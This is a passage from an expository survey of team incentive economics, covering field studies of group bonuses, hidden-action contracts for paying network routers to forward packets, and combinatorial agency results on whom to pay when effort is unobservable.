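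Knez and Simester attribute the Continental result to mutual monitoring. Nobody could monitor 35,000 colleagues, but Continental organised its staff into autonomous work groups whose members could monitor one another. The students in Nalbantian and Schotter's experiment could not do this, and their effort fell under equal shares. The contrast is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because an airline differs from a laboratory in many other ways.

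The bakery chain offers a more direct test. About 30 per cent of its staff were "mini-jobbers", who earned up to €450 a month tax-free, and German tax rules meant the chain had to exclude them from the bonus. Their colleagues, who could earn it, had a reason to press them to work harder. But the bonus had much less effect in shops that relied heavily on mini-jobbers, and no effect where they worked more than a certain share of the hours. Friebel and colleagues concluded that peer pressure had failed. It may work better on people who will share the reward, since mini-jobbers could fairly object that they would get none of the bonus.

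The same pattern suggests that workers' efforts were complements, because the effect of the bonus disappeared while some of the staff could still earn it. If each person's effort simply added to sales, the effect should have shrunk roughly in line with the hours worked by people who could not earn the bonus. Efforts were probably complements because workers helped each other. An assistant on a quiet shift can make sandwiches for the next shift, or leave the oven half-cleaned to serve a growing queue. A bonus for individual sales would discourage both kinds of help.

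Other details fit this account. The bonus brought in more customers without raising the amount each one spent, and it worked best in areas with expensive property, where Friebel and colleagues expected more office workers to arrive at the same busy times. If anything, it worked better in larger shops, although each person's share of the bonus was smaller. However, the chain randomized only the bonus, not the number of mini-jobbers, so shops that employed many of them may have differed in other ways.

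Group pay can change who works with whom, which is called sorting. The bakery study can rule this out because head office assigns staff to shops and they do not move. Elsewhere sorting can have a large effect. *Team Incentives* reports an experiment inside a firm whose workers chose their own teammates. When the firm ranked the teams, average productivity fell by 14 per cent, with losses only among the weakest teams. Prizes for the best teams raised average productivity by 24 per cent, but only the strongest teams improved. Both changes led workers to team up with people of similar ability instead of their friends.

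That kind of sorting can reduce output if strong and weak workers would produce more together. Foucart, Tan and Zhao (2025), in *Endogenous Formation of Optimal Teams*, show that prizes for the best team lead people of similar ability to team up even when mixed teams would produce more. Equal sharing produces the right teams but leaves their members free to shirk, so Foucart and colleagues recommend combining team and individual rewards. Feess and Nardi (2017), in *Gender, self-selection and moral hazard in teams*, separated sorting from effort in a laboratory by letting some people choose how they were paid and assigning the others at random. They found that women chose equal sharing more often than men.

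Concern for teammates is easiest to detect in a laboratory, where students who contribute at a loss have no job to protect. It also appears at work, where it can lower output. At a Kenyan flower plant, one worker supplies flowers to two others, who arrange them into bunches, and an essentially random rotation decides who works with whom. In *Ethnic Divisions and Production in Firms*, Hjort (2014) found that suppliers passed too few flowers to workers from rival ethnic groups, a result that workers' choice of teammates cannot explain because the rotation assigned them.

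A recent laboratory study suggests that guilt can have the opposite effect. In *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers*, Freeman, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave participants real tasks and paid them by equal sharing, by individual piece rate or by giving everything to the winner. Teams produced most under equal sharing, though participants preferred piece rates. The NBER version of the paper attributes the gain to less able workers, who may have felt guilty about living off the others. The evidence that equal sharing outperforms piece rates is weaker than the evidence that it outperforms winner-takes-all, because the 2022 abstract reported similar productivity under equal sharing and piece rates. Each person's contribution was also identifiable, so the experiment is weak evidence about teams in which nobody can tell who did the work.

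Selfish workers may have reason not to free-ride if other employers can see their team's results. Meagher and Prasad consider a team that solves a problem together, so that every member knows the solution and can take it to another firm. Good results suggest that the idea is valuable and raise the wage each member can expect elsewhere. One member's effort can therefore benefit every member in full, much as if each had bought the whole output. Rival employers pay for this benefit, and nobody has to post a bond. This works only if the members share their ideas. If each solves a separate problem, outsiders cannot tell whose idea produced the result, and members again have reason to free-ride.

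## 2005 to 2007: Paying routers to forward packets when only delivery is seen

Bakery assistants on the same shift know one another and can see who is cleaning the oven. The owners of the machines that relay data across a network may never meet, and the people whose data they carry usually can't see what any of them did.

Data travels in small blocks called packets. When a sender cannot reach the receiver directly, other machines (nodes) have to pass each packet along. On the Internet these nodes belong to separate companies, and in a neighbourhood wireless network they may belong to different households. Forwarding a stranger's packet uses bandwidth and energy and gains the node's owner nothing, so the owner has a reason to drop it. The sender can't tell whether a packet was dropped deliberately or lost to interference or congestion.

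*Hidden-Action in Multi-Hop Routing* (2005), by Feldman, Chuang and colleagues, works out how a sender could pay routers to forward packets. A packet passes through n independently owned nodes, which takes n + 1 hops. Each hop loses the packet with probability k even if everyone does their job. An owner whose node receives the packet can forward it at a cost of c or drop it at no cost. The sender is the principal, sees only whether the packet arrived, and offers each owner a contract in advance. The model assumes that everyone is risk-neutral, that the sender can't deny that a packet arrived, and that someone guarantees the payments.

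### A bonus for delivery

After node i forwards the packet, it has n − i + 1 hops left to survive, counting the one it is starting. If the later owners all forward it too, it arrives with probability (1 − k)^(n − i + 1). The owner of node i will therefore forward it for a delivery bonus of sᵢ if

(1 − k)^(n − i + 1) · sᵢ ≥ c

The cheapest contract pays nothing if the packet fails to arrive, and otherwise pays

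sᵢ = c/(1 − k)^(n − i + 1)

When the owner of node i signs the contract, the packet's chance of completing all n + 1 hops is (1 − k)^(n + 1). Multiplying this by the bonus gives an expected payment of (1 − k)^i · c. The owner's expected cost is the same, because the owner bears the cost c only if the packet reaches node i, which happens with probability (1 − k)^i. No owner would accept less, so the sender pays no more on average than if effort were visible.

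Suppose there are two nodes, each hop loses half the packets, and forwarding costs 1.5.

| | Chance that the packet gets there | Bonus on delivery | Expected pay | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First node | 0.5 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Second node | 0.25 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The first owner's bonus is larger because the packet must still survive two hops instead of one. The sender pays a total of 9 when the packet arrives, which happens one time in eight, so the expected payment is 1.125.

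The owners keep no rent, although the sender never fines them. The executive in the earlier example kept a rent because he could shirk and still succeed half the time, collecting the bonus of 25. An owner who drops the packet is certain to get nothing, the same as for refusing the contract. The smallest bonus that makes forwarding worthwhile is therefore also the smallest that makes the contract worth accepting.

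### Why the 1982 theorem does not apply

Holmström's theorem concerns partners who divide the whole output among themselves. Here the sender is outside the team and acts as a budget breaker, keeping whatever a delivery is worth beyond the 9 paid in bonuses. Sending a packet is efficient only if its delivery is worth at least 9, because a one-in-eight chance of delivery has to cover the expected cost of 1.125. The sender of such a packet therefore never gains from losing it.

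In this version of the problem, the owners could manage without an outsider. If they jointly owned a delivery worth 12, they could give 8 to the first owner and 4 to the second, and both would forward the packet. They would divide exactly what they produced, either 12 or nothing. The theorem doesn't rule this out because an owner, like each of the two loaders, can't cut effort slightly. An owner can only forward the packet or drop it, and dropping it destroys the delivery's entire value.

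The order of work also helps, because an owner who holds the packet knows that every earlier owner forwarded it. So nobody has to report on anyone else. Strausz's partners on an assembly line had the same advantage.

### Longer paths cost a little more

Feldman and colleagues also proved that, when two paths have the same total forwarding cost and the same chance of delivery, the shorter one has the lower expected payment. Their example compares the two-node path with a three-node path on which each hop loses 40.5 per cent of packets and forwarding costs each node 1. Both paths have a total cost of 3 and deliver about one packet in eight.

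The bonuses on the longer path are about 4.75, 2.82 and 1.68. The packet reaches the three nodes with probabilities of 0.595, 0.354 and 0.211, so the expected total payment is 1.160. The article prints expected payments of 0.948 for the shorter path and 1.313 for the longer, but its formula gives 1.125 and 1.160. The shorter path is still cheaper, but by about 3 per cent rather than the 28 per cent implied by the printed figures. On both paths the sender pays exactly what the owners expect to spend, so the difference is not a rent.

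### Letting each owner hire the next

A sender may find it impractical to deal with every owner along a path. Under what Feldman and colleagues call recursive contracts, the sender hires only the first owner, who hires the second, and so on. On the two-node path, the sender promises 9 to the first owner for a delivery, and the first owner promises 3 to the second.

The first owner can't gain by offering less than 3. If offered 2.90, the second owner would expect 1.45 from forwarding, less than the 1.5 it costs, so the packet would go no further and the first owner would earn nothing. After passing on 3, the first owner is left with 6, as under a direct contract. Feldman and colleagues proved that the expected total is the same under both arrangements for any number of nodes.

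The sender no longer needs to know who the later owners are, but still needs to know how many there are and each one's costs, not just the total. If forwarding costs 1 at the first node and 2 at the second, the sender must promise 8, but if the costs are swapped, it must promise 10. The packet reaches the first node more often, so a high cost there adds more to the payment the sender must promise.

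### What the sender gains from watching each hop

If it cost nothing to see how far each packet gets, the sender could pay an owner whenever the packet reaches the next node, whatever happens to it afterwards. The bonus is c/(1 − k), or 3 for each owner in the example. The first owner earns it one time in four and the second one time in eight, so the expected total is again 1.125. The total couldn't be lower, because the owners were already only breaking even.

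Monitoring each hop makes the contract more reliable. When the sender pays only for delivery, the first owner's effort is wasted if the second drops the packet. Everyone forwarding is then a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on each owner trusting the later ones. When the sender pays hop by hop, forwarding is a dominant strategy because it is at least as good as dropping, whatever the others do. Hop-by-hop contracts are also the same for every owner, whereas delivery bonuses depend on the owner's place in the line.

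Owners who dislike risk would have another reason to prefer payment by the hop. For each packet forwarded, the first owner is paid 3 with probability 1/2 instead of 6 with probability 1/4. But the difference in risk matters little to an owner who forwards millions of packets, as long as the losses are largely independent.

### When a careless node may still succeed

An owner can also shirk without dropping the packet. A router may give it low priority, making it more likely to get lost in heavy traffic. A network may hand it over at the nearest exit instead of carrying it closer to its destination, which engineers call hot-potato routing. In a second version of the model, Feldman and colleagues assumed that a node passes the packet on with probability 1 − k if its owner shirks and 1 − k + q if its owner makes an effort.

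Suppose these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.9, care costs 1, and a delivery is worth 6. There are two nodes, and the sender's own hop succeeds with probability 0.9. If both owners take care, the packet arrives with probability 0.729 and the expected cost is 1.71, which leaves a surplus of 2.66. The surplus is at most 2.38 if only one takes care and 1.94 if neither does, so the first best requires care from both.

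Care raises the chance that a packet survives the next hop by 0.3. The second owner handles the last hop, so that owner's pay after a delivery must exceed pay after a loss by at least 1/0.3, or 3.33. A packet leaving the first owner must still survive the second hop, which it does with probability 0.9, so the first owner's pay gap must be at least 1/(0.3 × 0.9), or 3.70.

The table shows the cheapest contracts that provide these gaps. When the sender monitors each hop, a node's payments apply only to packets that reach it and depend on whether those packets reach the next node.

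| Contract | First owner: success / failure | Second owner: success / failure | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines, only delivery seen | 1.90 / −1.80 | 1.71 / −1.62 | 1.71 |
| Fines, every hop seen | 1.33 / −2.00 | 1.33 / −2.00 | 1.71 |
| No fines, only delivery seen | 3.70 / 0 | 3.33 / 0 | 5.13 |
| No fines, every hop seen | 3.33 / 0 | 3.33 / 0 | 5.13 |

With fines, the expected total equals the expected cost, so the sender can reach the first best. But the sender keeps 2.38 of the 6 after a delivery and collects 3.42 in fines after a loss, so it does better if the packet disappears. Like the outsider in Eswaran and Kotwal's objection to budget breakers, the sender could profit from sabotage, for instance by transmitting the packet badly. The model excludes this by assuming that the sender's own hop works as well as a careful owner's.

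The owners also could not avoid the outsider by owning the delivery themselves, as they could when shirking meant dropping the packet, because the two gaps add up to 7.04 and a delivery adds only 6 to what they can divide. This is Holmström's problem again, in a network where a packet may get through even if someone shirks.

Many owners would refuse a contract that fines them for lost packets, especially packets that never reached them. Feldman and colleagues proved that if payments can't be negative, expected pay must exceed expected cost, though they gave no figure for the difference. It follows from the incentive constraint. Take an owner whose node has just received a packet, and let D be the chance that the packet arrives if it gets past the next hop. The bonus b must satisfy

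(0.9 − 0.6) · D · b ≥ 1

so D · b is at least 1/0.3. The owner's expected pay for taking care is 0.9 · D · b, which comes to 3. Care costs only 1, so the owner keeps a rent of 2. A careless owner would also get 2, because 0.6 · D · b equals 2. The sender has to pay that much to anyone who could shirk and still collect the bonus.

Monitoring each hop doesn't reduce this rent. A careful node is one and a half times as likely as a careless one to get a packet past the next hop. It is also one and a half times as likely to get the packet delivered, because later losses reduce the careful and careless nodes' chances in the same proportion, so success at either point is equally good evidence of care. In the example, the sender would have to pay three times the expected cost with or without monitoring. With a delivery worth only 6, the sender does best to pay nobody and accept careless service.

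Recursive contracts are also less attractive without fines. If the sender promises the first owner 7.04, the sum of the two bonuses, the first owner is supposed to pass on 3.33. The first owner's expected gain for each packet that reaches the first node is then 2, but it rises to 2.80 if the second owner is offered nothing, because a careless second node still forwards 60 per cent of packets. Baliga and Sjöström's builder was similarly tempted to save the architect's fee and accept a poor plan. To remove the first owner's temptation, the sender would have to promise 10, which raises the sender's expected payment from 5.13 to 7.29.

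A sender may also want to pay only some of the owners, though this makes no sense when one dropped packet makes the whole transfer fail. Feldman and colleagues found that the sender should then choose the nodes closest to the destination. With fines available, the sender expects to pay 0.54 for care at the second node alone and 0.90 for care at the first alone, although either raises the chance of delivery equally. The second node is cheaper because some packets never reach it.

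### When the sender does not know the costs

All these contracts require the sender to know what forwarding costs each owner, and an owner who expects to be paid for costs has reason to exaggerate them. Earlier work on routing had solved that problem while ignoring hidden effort. Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and colleagues, in *A BGP-based Mechanism for Lowest-Cost Routing*, studied the networks that make up the Internet, which exchange routes through a system called the Border Gateway Protocol. Each network states its cost, and packets take the route with the lowest total. The payment to a network on that route is

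pᵢ = (total cost of the best route that avoids i) − (cost of the other networks on the chosen route)

For example, one route has two nodes with costs of 1 and 2, and the only alternative costs 5. The first node's owner receives 5 − 2 = 3, and the second's receives 5 − 1 = 4. If the first owner claims a cost of 2.5, the route still wins and the payment is still 3. If the owner claims more than 3, the traffic takes the other route. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, for much the same reason as under Groves's rule. Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that only this rule makes honesty a dominant strategy while paying nothing to networks that carry no traffic for others. The rule requires a route around each network, since otherwise the network's owner could demand any price.

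Feldman and colleagues added the delivery bonus to this scheme by dividing each payment pᵢ by (1 − k)^(n − i + 1). If each hop loses half the packets, the first owner in the example gets 3/0.25, or 12, for a delivery, and the second gets 4/0.5, or 8. Owners who state their costs truthfully and forward the packet are then in a Nash equilibrium. If the sender pays for each hop instead, doing so is a dominant strategy. The sender must pay nothing when delivery fails. Otherwise, an owner could claim a tiny cost to win the business, drop every packet and still make money.

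The expected total is now 2.5, compared with 1 if the sender had known the costs. An auction that pays the owners what they ask would be cheaper. When separate routes compete, Feldman and colleagues found that the sender's loss under such an auction is the difference in cost between the best route and the second best. In the example without packet losses, the sender would pay 5 in total instead of 7 for a route whose true cost is 3.

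When losses are frequent, the combined scheme can choose a route with a higher expected cost, because it minimizes the sum of the nodes' costs as though every packet reached every node. Suppose each hop loses half the packets, and one route costs 3 at its first node and 0.5 at its second, while another costs 0.5 and then 3.5. The scheme chooses the first route because its total is 3.5 instead of 4. But the expected cost is 1.63 on the first route and only 1.13 on the second, because many packets are lost before they reach the second route's expensive node.

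Recursive contracts may not work at all when costs are hidden. Suppose the sender promises the first owner 20 for a delivery and expects 8 of it to go to the second. The second owner has truthfully reported a cost of 2 and would forward the packet for 4, so the first owner gains by offering 4 and keeping the rest. If the second owner foresees this, bidding truthfully is no longer the best strategy. Feldman and colleagues left open whether any recursive contract could avoid the problem.

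### Several routes, several senders and owners who cooperate

Two years later Feldman and colleagues published a journal version, *Hidden-Action in Network Routing* (2007), which extended the analysis of monitoring to different network layouts. They concluded that, depending on the layout, monitoring each hop or each path may not benefit the sender or the network as a whole.

The network's layout can matter, for example when the sender sends copies of a packet along two routes. Each route has one node, forwarding costs its owner 1, and every hop loses half the packets. The sender can't impose fines and pays both owners a bonus if either copy arrives, so an owner who drops a copy may still get paid. For an owner who has received a copy, forwarding it raises the chance of a delivery from 0.25 to 0.625. Each owner's bonus therefore has to be 2.67, and the expected total payment is 2.33. If the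 sender can see which copies arrive, it can pay each owner only for the copy on that owner's route. A bonus of 2 is then enough, and the expected total falls to 1. Watching the paths saves money here because a packet can arrive even if one owner drops it, whereas on a single path every owner has to forward it.

The 2005 article listed several problems for later work, including that everyone forwarding isn't the only equilibrium. With bonuses of exactly 6 and 3, each owner only breaks even by forwarding and might just as well drop the packet. A slightly larger bonus largely solves this if each owner decides whether to forward after the packet reaches them. The second owner then prefers to forward it, and the first can count on that.

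*Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* (2014) points out that network operators make some decisions about effort in advance and simultaneously, unlike the decision to forward a packet. If each owner on the two-node path had to spend 1.5 in advance, each bonus would have to be 12. An owner who expected the other not to spend would then lose 1.5 by spending, even if the bonus were slightly larger.

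Feldman and colleagues also did not examine collusion. When costs are known and any dropped packet means failure, owners on a path can't profit by agreeing to shirk, because they would all earn nothing. They could profit by colluding when costs are hidden. In the example with payments of 3 and 4, the first owner can claim a cost of 0 instead of 1. The first owner is still paid 3, but the second is paid 5 instead of 4, and the two can share the extra 1.

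Congestion was another open problem. Preliminary results suggested that when several senders want the same node's limited capacity, the one with the highest demand pays a premium, even if everyone knows the costs. The premium depends on the second-highest demand. If congestion also makes losses more likely, a sender with a cheap alternative route can end up worse off than a rival with an expensive one.

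### Credit, reputation and audits

Delivery bonuses were one of many proposals for making nodes cooperate. In *Nash Equilibria of Packet Forwarding Strategies in Wireless Ad Hoc Networks*, Félegyházi, Hubaux and Buttyán observed that nobody had formally justified the need for incentives, and they modelled whether nodes would cooperate without them.

The simplest incentive is barter, in which an owner forwards packets only for those who do the same in return. In *Experiences Applying Game Theory to System Design*, Mahajan, Rodrig and colleagues (2004) reported that they rejected barter for wireless networks because a node on the edge of a network needs others to carry its packets, but nobody needs it to carry theirs. Schemes in which each node matches the forwarding rate it observes in others have the same problem, because the others lose nothing by dropping an edge node's packets.

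A virtual currency lets owners earn credit and spend it later. But an edge node may never earn enough to send its own packets, while a well-placed node may accumulate more credit than it can use and stop forwarding. Giving everyone some credit helps edge nodes but still limits how much they can send. Mahajan and colleagues noted that owners would always want more of a currency only if it was worth something outside the network. Feldman and colleagues' contracts assume payment in such a currency, so the owner of a busy node would have no reason to stop forwarding. An edge node's owner could also send packets without forwarding any, but would have to pay with money from elsewhere.

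Reputation schemes punish owners for past behaviour, so nodes must have identities they can't easily discard. Another approach detects nodes that drop packets and routes traffic around them. Feldman and colleagues objected that this rewards selfish owners, who wanted to avoid the work anyway. Some payment schemes required nodes to send receipts to a trusted third party. A proposed system of "packet obituaries" would have reported either that a packet was delivered or the last network it reached. Feldman and colleagues thought such audits could help senders learn about network conditions, but argued that senders might not need them to decide whom to pay.

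*Designing Enforceable Network Contracts* examined how contracts and audits work together, comparing contracts that cover a whole path with contracts between pairs of networks. It found that only a constant amount of monitoring is necessary when path contracts give everyone a reason to forward traffic.

### Catching free-riders without paying anyone

In *Sustaining Cooperation in Multi-Hop Wireless Networks*, Mahajan and colleagues describe Catch, a system they built that punishes free-riders instead of paying nodes to cooperate. In tests on 15 computers in an office building, they first let three nodes free-ride without punishment. Those three sent and received data about five times as fast as when they had to cooperate, while the other twelve lost a quarter of their speed.

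Detecting free-riders is difficult because a node that drops its neighbours' packets may look as if it just has a poor connection. Catch has the neighbours send the node anonymous test messages, which it must repeat. A free-rider needs at least one neighbour to carry its own packets, and because it can't tell which tests come from that neighbour, it has to answer them all. The neighbours can then compare how many test messages it repeats with how many of their packets it forwards.

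The neighbours also need to coordinate a punishment, even if the free-rider is their only link to one another. After the test messages in each round, every neighbour gives the node a coded version of a secret number to pass on, then reveals the number itself only if the node has behaved well. If a number is missing, the others know that somebody is dissatisfied. The free-rider can't suppress this signal, because it is the absence of a message. After too many failures, all the neighbours refuse to carry the node's packets for a fixed period.

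In one test, Catch identified and cut off three free-riders within about eight minutes. When a node dropped only 10 per cent of packets, detection took under nine one-minute rounds on average, or nearly 30 rounds if it dropped packets from only one neighbour. Two five-hour trials with honest nodes produced one false accusation. The extra messages used about 3 per cent of the data rate that honest nodes achieved.

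Catch depends on most nodes cooperating, including in punishing free-riders. Nodes must cut off a free-riding neighbour even if it still forwards their own packets. The system also requires identities that nobody can forge, and Mahajan and colleagues did not design it to resist collusion. A cheater who could tell neighbours apart by signal strength would have avoided an average of 54 per cent of its forwarding work in the office building. Delivery bonuses don't rely on this kind of cooperation, but they require money, a way to collect it and reliable estimates of costs and losses.

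### Whether the theory helps engineers

Mahajan and colleagues had hoped to use game theory to find a provably cheat-proof scheme, and in 2004 they explained why they gave up. Their reasons apply directly to delivery bonuses, because collecting payments requires secure identities and trusted accounting, through either a central service or tamper-proof hardware. Feldman and colleagues assumed that a separate system would handle payments, but in a small wireless network, the burden of running that system could outweigh the benefit of the extra cooperation.

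Losses are also hard to predict. A wireless node may have to transmit a packet several times before it gets through, so even the owner doesn't know in advance what forwarding will cost. The exact bonuses leave no margin for error. If each hop on the two-node path loses 55 per cent of packets instead of 50, a bonus of 6 gives the first owner an expected payment of 1.22 for work that costs 1.5. The owner would then do better to drop the packet unless the bonus were raised to at least 7.41. A sender who raises bonuses to allow for such errors pays some rent whenever conditions are better than assumed.

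Another objection is that when an Internet company reveals what it costs to carry traffic between two cities, its rivals can use that information to decide where to undercut it. A payment rule can make honesty the best strategy within the auction without compensating the company for this later damage. In their work on routes between Internet companies, Mahajan and colleagues instead let each company express its preferences in numbers that revealed nothing about its costs, and accepted that a company could misstate these numbers.

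They came to suspect that their original goals were impossible, and that they should have used the theory to find that out. In *Research on game-theoretic protocols for MAC layer in wireless networks*, a message to a mailing list for network researchers nine years later, Mahajan (2013) said that game-theoretic models had not been an easy or productive route to practical designs, though they had been useful for analysing designs informally.

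Delivery bonuses do not appear to have come into general use on the Internet. Feldman and colleagues noted in 2005 that the Border Gateway Protocol showed which networks lay along a route but not what they charged, and that it gave senders no way to contract with them directly. A more recent working relay network, HOPR, records channels between its nodes on a blockchain. *Path-finding* (Csóka, 2026) specifies how a HOPR node chooses a route. The node lists possible paths, scores them using measurements of each link's quality, and checks them against the recorded channels. It therefore uses the kind of link-by-link information that Feldman and colleagues' sender could do without. The specification does not provide evidence on whether paying for delivery makes relay owners more careful.

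## 2006 to 2012: Which agents are worth paying, and what hidden effort costs

If a packet follows a single path and any owner along it can drop the packet, the sender has to pay every owner or nobody. Many joint projects leave more choice about whom to pay. A message sent along two routes needs only one to work, and a firm may launch a product successfully even if some subcontractors make little effort. Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2006), in *Combinatorial Agency*, asked which team members a principal should pay to work when only the joint result is visible. Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial agency*, extended the analysis and corrected some of its figures.

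In the model, each agent either works, at a cost of c, or shirks at no cost, and the project either succeeds or fails. The success function t(S) gives the probability of success when the agents in the set S work and the rest shirk. A success is worth v to the principal, who knows t and wants to maximise profit.

The principal keeps whatever remains after paying the agents, so the budget doesn't have to balance. Limited liability prevents the first best, because the principal cannot fine anyone. Babaioff and colleagues also assume that if a contract allows several Nash equilibria, the agents play the one best for the principal.

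### The smallest bonus and the rent it leaves

The cheapest contract pays nothing after a failure, so the principal only has to choose a success bonus for each agent. Suppose the principal wants everyone in S to work. If agent i works for a bonus of bᵢ, he expects t(S) · bᵢ − c. If he alone shirks, the probability of success falls to t(S without i) and he expects t(S without i) · bᵢ. The smallest bonus that makes working at least as good is therefore

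bᵢ = c / [t(S) − t(S without i)]

which is the cost of his effort divided by its effect on the probability of success. Multiplying this bonus by t(S) and subtracting c gives his rent:

rent = c · t(S without i) / [t(S) − t(S without i)]

An agent's rent is large if the project would often succeed without his effort, because he could shirk and still expect to collect the bonus. The rent is zero if his shirking guarantees failure, which is why owners who could only forward or drop a packet earned none.

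### When both tasks must succeed

Babaioff and colleagues work through two examples with two agents, each responsible for one task. Effort costs 1. A task succeeds with probability 3/4 if its agent works and 1/4 if he shirks.

In the first example, the project succeeds only if both tasks do, as when a packet has to cross two links in series.

| Agents hired | Chance of success | Bonus for each | Expected total pay | Principal's profit |
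|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/16 | – | 0 | v/16 |
| One | 3/16 | 8 | 1.5 | 3v/16 − 1.5 |
| Both | 9/16 | 8/3 | 3 | 9v/16 − 3 |

A lone worker needs a bonus of 8 because his effort raises the chance of success by only 2/16. If his colleague also works, the same effort raises it by 6/16, and a bonus of 8/3 is enough.

As the project's value v rises above 6, the principal goes straight from hiring nobody to hiring both agents. Hiring just one is never the best choice. It beats hiring nobody only when v is above 12, and when v is 12 the principal would earn 3.75 with both agents and 0.75 with one.

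If the principal could see effort, she could pay each agent 1 for working, and hiring both would be worthwhile whenever v exceeded 4. Because she can't, she would have to pay each agent 1.5 on average, including a rent of 0.5, so she hires nobody when v is between 4 and 6, even though the project would be worth the effort.

### When one success is enough

In the second example, the project succeeds if at least one task succeeds, as when a sender transmits copies of a message along two parallel routes.

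| Agents hired | Chance of success | Bonus for each | Expected total pay | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7/16 | – | 0 | 7v/16 |
| One | 13/16 | 8/3 | 2.17 | 13v/16 − 2.17 |
| Both | 15/16 | 8 | 15 | 15v/16 − 15 |

The principal now hires one agent when v reaches 52/9 (about 5.8) and the second when v reaches 308/3 (about 102.7). The 2006 paper puts the second threshold at 128/3 because it counts only one of the two bonuses. If the principal could see effort, the thresholds would be 8/3 and 8.

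The second agent's effort costs only 1, but hiring him adds 12.83 to the expected wage bill. His own expected pay is 7.50, because he could shirk and still collect the bonus 13 times in 16. The first agent's expected pay also rises, from 2.17 to 7.50, because the project no longer depends on him as much. In the series example, by contrast, hiring a second agent leaves the first agent's expected pay at 1.5.

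### Teams that jump in size and teams that grow

Babaioff and colleagues proved that these patterns hold for any number of identical agents with separate tasks. If every task must succeed, the best team goes from no agents to all of them at a single project value. If one success is enough, the team grows by one agent at a time as the project's value rises. Both results hold whether or not the principal can see effort.

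They also found the exact conditions for other kinds of project, provided that effort costs every agent the same. Let Q(S) be the expected total pay needed to make the agents in S work. Hiring them is better than hiring nobody when v exceeds

Q(S) / [t(S) − t(nobody)]

The best team jumps from no agents to all of them if and only if this break-even value is lower for the full team than for any smaller team. In the series example, the break-even value is 6 for a team of both agents and 12 for a team of one.

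For gradual growth, what matters is the cost of each additional agent. If the agents are interchangeable, so that only the number who work matters, the team grows one by one if and only if

(Qₖ₊₁ − Qₖ) / (tₖ₊₁ − tₖ)

rises with every agent hired, where Qₖ is the expected pay for k agents and tₖ is their chance of success. This ratio is also the project value at which it becomes worth hiring the next agent. In the parallel example, it is 5.8 for the first agent and 102.7 for the second.

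When agents' efforts are complements, the principal tends to jump from hiring nobody to hiring everyone as the value of success, v, rises, but not always if effort is hidden. Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.1 if nobody works, 0.4 if one agent does and 0.9 if both do, and effort costs 1 per agent. The efforts are complements because the second agent adds 0.5 to the probability of success and the first adds only 0.3. If the principal could see effort, she would hire both agents once v exceeded 2.5. With hidden effort, she hires one agent when v reaches 4.44 and the other when it reaches 4.53.

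Rents cause the extra step. A lone worker receives a rent of 0.33, but each of two workers receives 0.80 because the project has a 40 per cent chance of success even if one of them shirks. Babaioff and colleagues showed that a stronger form of complementarity does guarantee a jump. It requires that the fraction of the chance of success due to an agent's effort does not fall when more of the others work. Here that fraction falls from three-quarters (0.3/0.4) to five-ninths (0.5/0.9).

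Projects that succeed only if a majority of their tasks do seem to combine both patterns. In the 2006 paper's simulations with five agents, the team first jumped to one, two or three agents, then grew one agent at a time. The first jump was to three when tasks rarely succeeded without effort. Babaioff and colleagues conjectured that something similar happens for any number of agents, but could not prove it.

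They suggest testing the theory by checking whether small changes in a project's value lead to large changes in team size where efforts are complements. Neither paper includes such a test.

### When a more productive agent loses the job

If the principal can see effort and effort costs every agent the same, a more productive agent always takes priority over a less productive one. This is no longer true when effort is hidden, because choosing one agent affects how much the principal must pay the others.

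Babaioff and colleagues give an example with three agents, whose effort again costs 1.

| Agents who work | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| First only | 0.95 |
| Second only, or third only | 0.01 |
| First and second | 0.9501 |
| First and third | 0.9901 |
| Second and third | 0.99 |
| All three | 0.9901 |

The first agent is more productive than the second whether or not the third works. If a success is worth 200, a principal who could see effort would hire the first and third agents. When effort is hidden, the principal earns the most by hiring the second and third, for a profit of 195.98.

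The third agent raises the chance of success by only four percentage points when he works with the first, so he needs a bonus of about 25, but with the second he raises it by 98 points and needs only 1.02. If a success is worth only 20, the principal hires the first agent alone and earns 18. As the project becomes more valuable, its chance of success never falls, but the principal may drop the most productive worker.

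An agent always takes priority over another if he is more productive and also makes everyone else's effort more effective. When every task must succeed, agents can be ranked on both properties at once by dividing each agent's chance of success with effort by his chance without it. The best team always consists of the agents with the highest ratios. For example, an agent whose effort raises his chance from 0.1 to 0.6, a ratio of 6, takes priority over one whose effort raises it from 0.45 to 0.9, a ratio of 2.

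### The price of unobservability

To measure the cost of hidden effort, Babaioff and colleagues divide the principal's profit when effort is visible by the profit when it is hidden. They call the highest value of this ratio, over all v, the price of unobservability. A second version uses total surplus instead of profit and has the same value in both two-agent examples.

The highest ratio always occurs at a value of v where the best team changes. In the series example, that value is 6. A principal who could see effort would hire both agents and earn 9 × 6/16 − 2, or 1.375. With hidden effort the profit is 0.375, so the highest ratio is 11/3, or about 3.7. In the parallel example, the highest ratio occurs when v is 52/9. The profit is 3.69 when the principal can see effort and 2.53 when effort is hidden, so the ratio is 19/13, or about 1.5.

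For n identical agents whose tasks must all succeed, the price is

(δ/γ)ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 − γ/δ

where δ is the chance that a task succeeds with effort and γ the chance without it. There is no upper limit. With ten agents and the same success rates as before, the price is about 19,700. If effort is too expensive to buy, the principal has to rely on luck, and ten idle agents succeed about once in a million attempts. Ten who work succeed about once in 18.

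With substitutes, the price for n agents is never more than 2n. No member of a team adds more to the chance of success than the best agent would add alone, so n agents together add at most n times as much as the best one. A principal who can't see effort can therefore stay within the bound by hiring only that agent or nobody. Babaioff and colleagues also found a case in which the price is at least n/2, so hidden effort can still be costly for large teams of substitutes.

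The 2006 paper found that the price never exceeds 2 for two parallel routes with success rates of γ and 1 − γ. It left open whether one fixed limit holds for every number of parallel routes. The later bound of 2n doesn't settle this, because it grows with n, the number of agents.

A high price can accompany a small loss. In the series of ten agents, the price is about 19,700 because the profit with hidden effort is close to zero. The principal would earn about 5 more if effort were visible, while the agents' effort costs 10. With two agents and success rates of 0.99 and 0.01, the price is about 100, but visible effort would add only 0.02 to the profit. As γ falls towards zero, the price rises without limit while the rents and the money at stake disappear.

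### When monitoring is worth its cost

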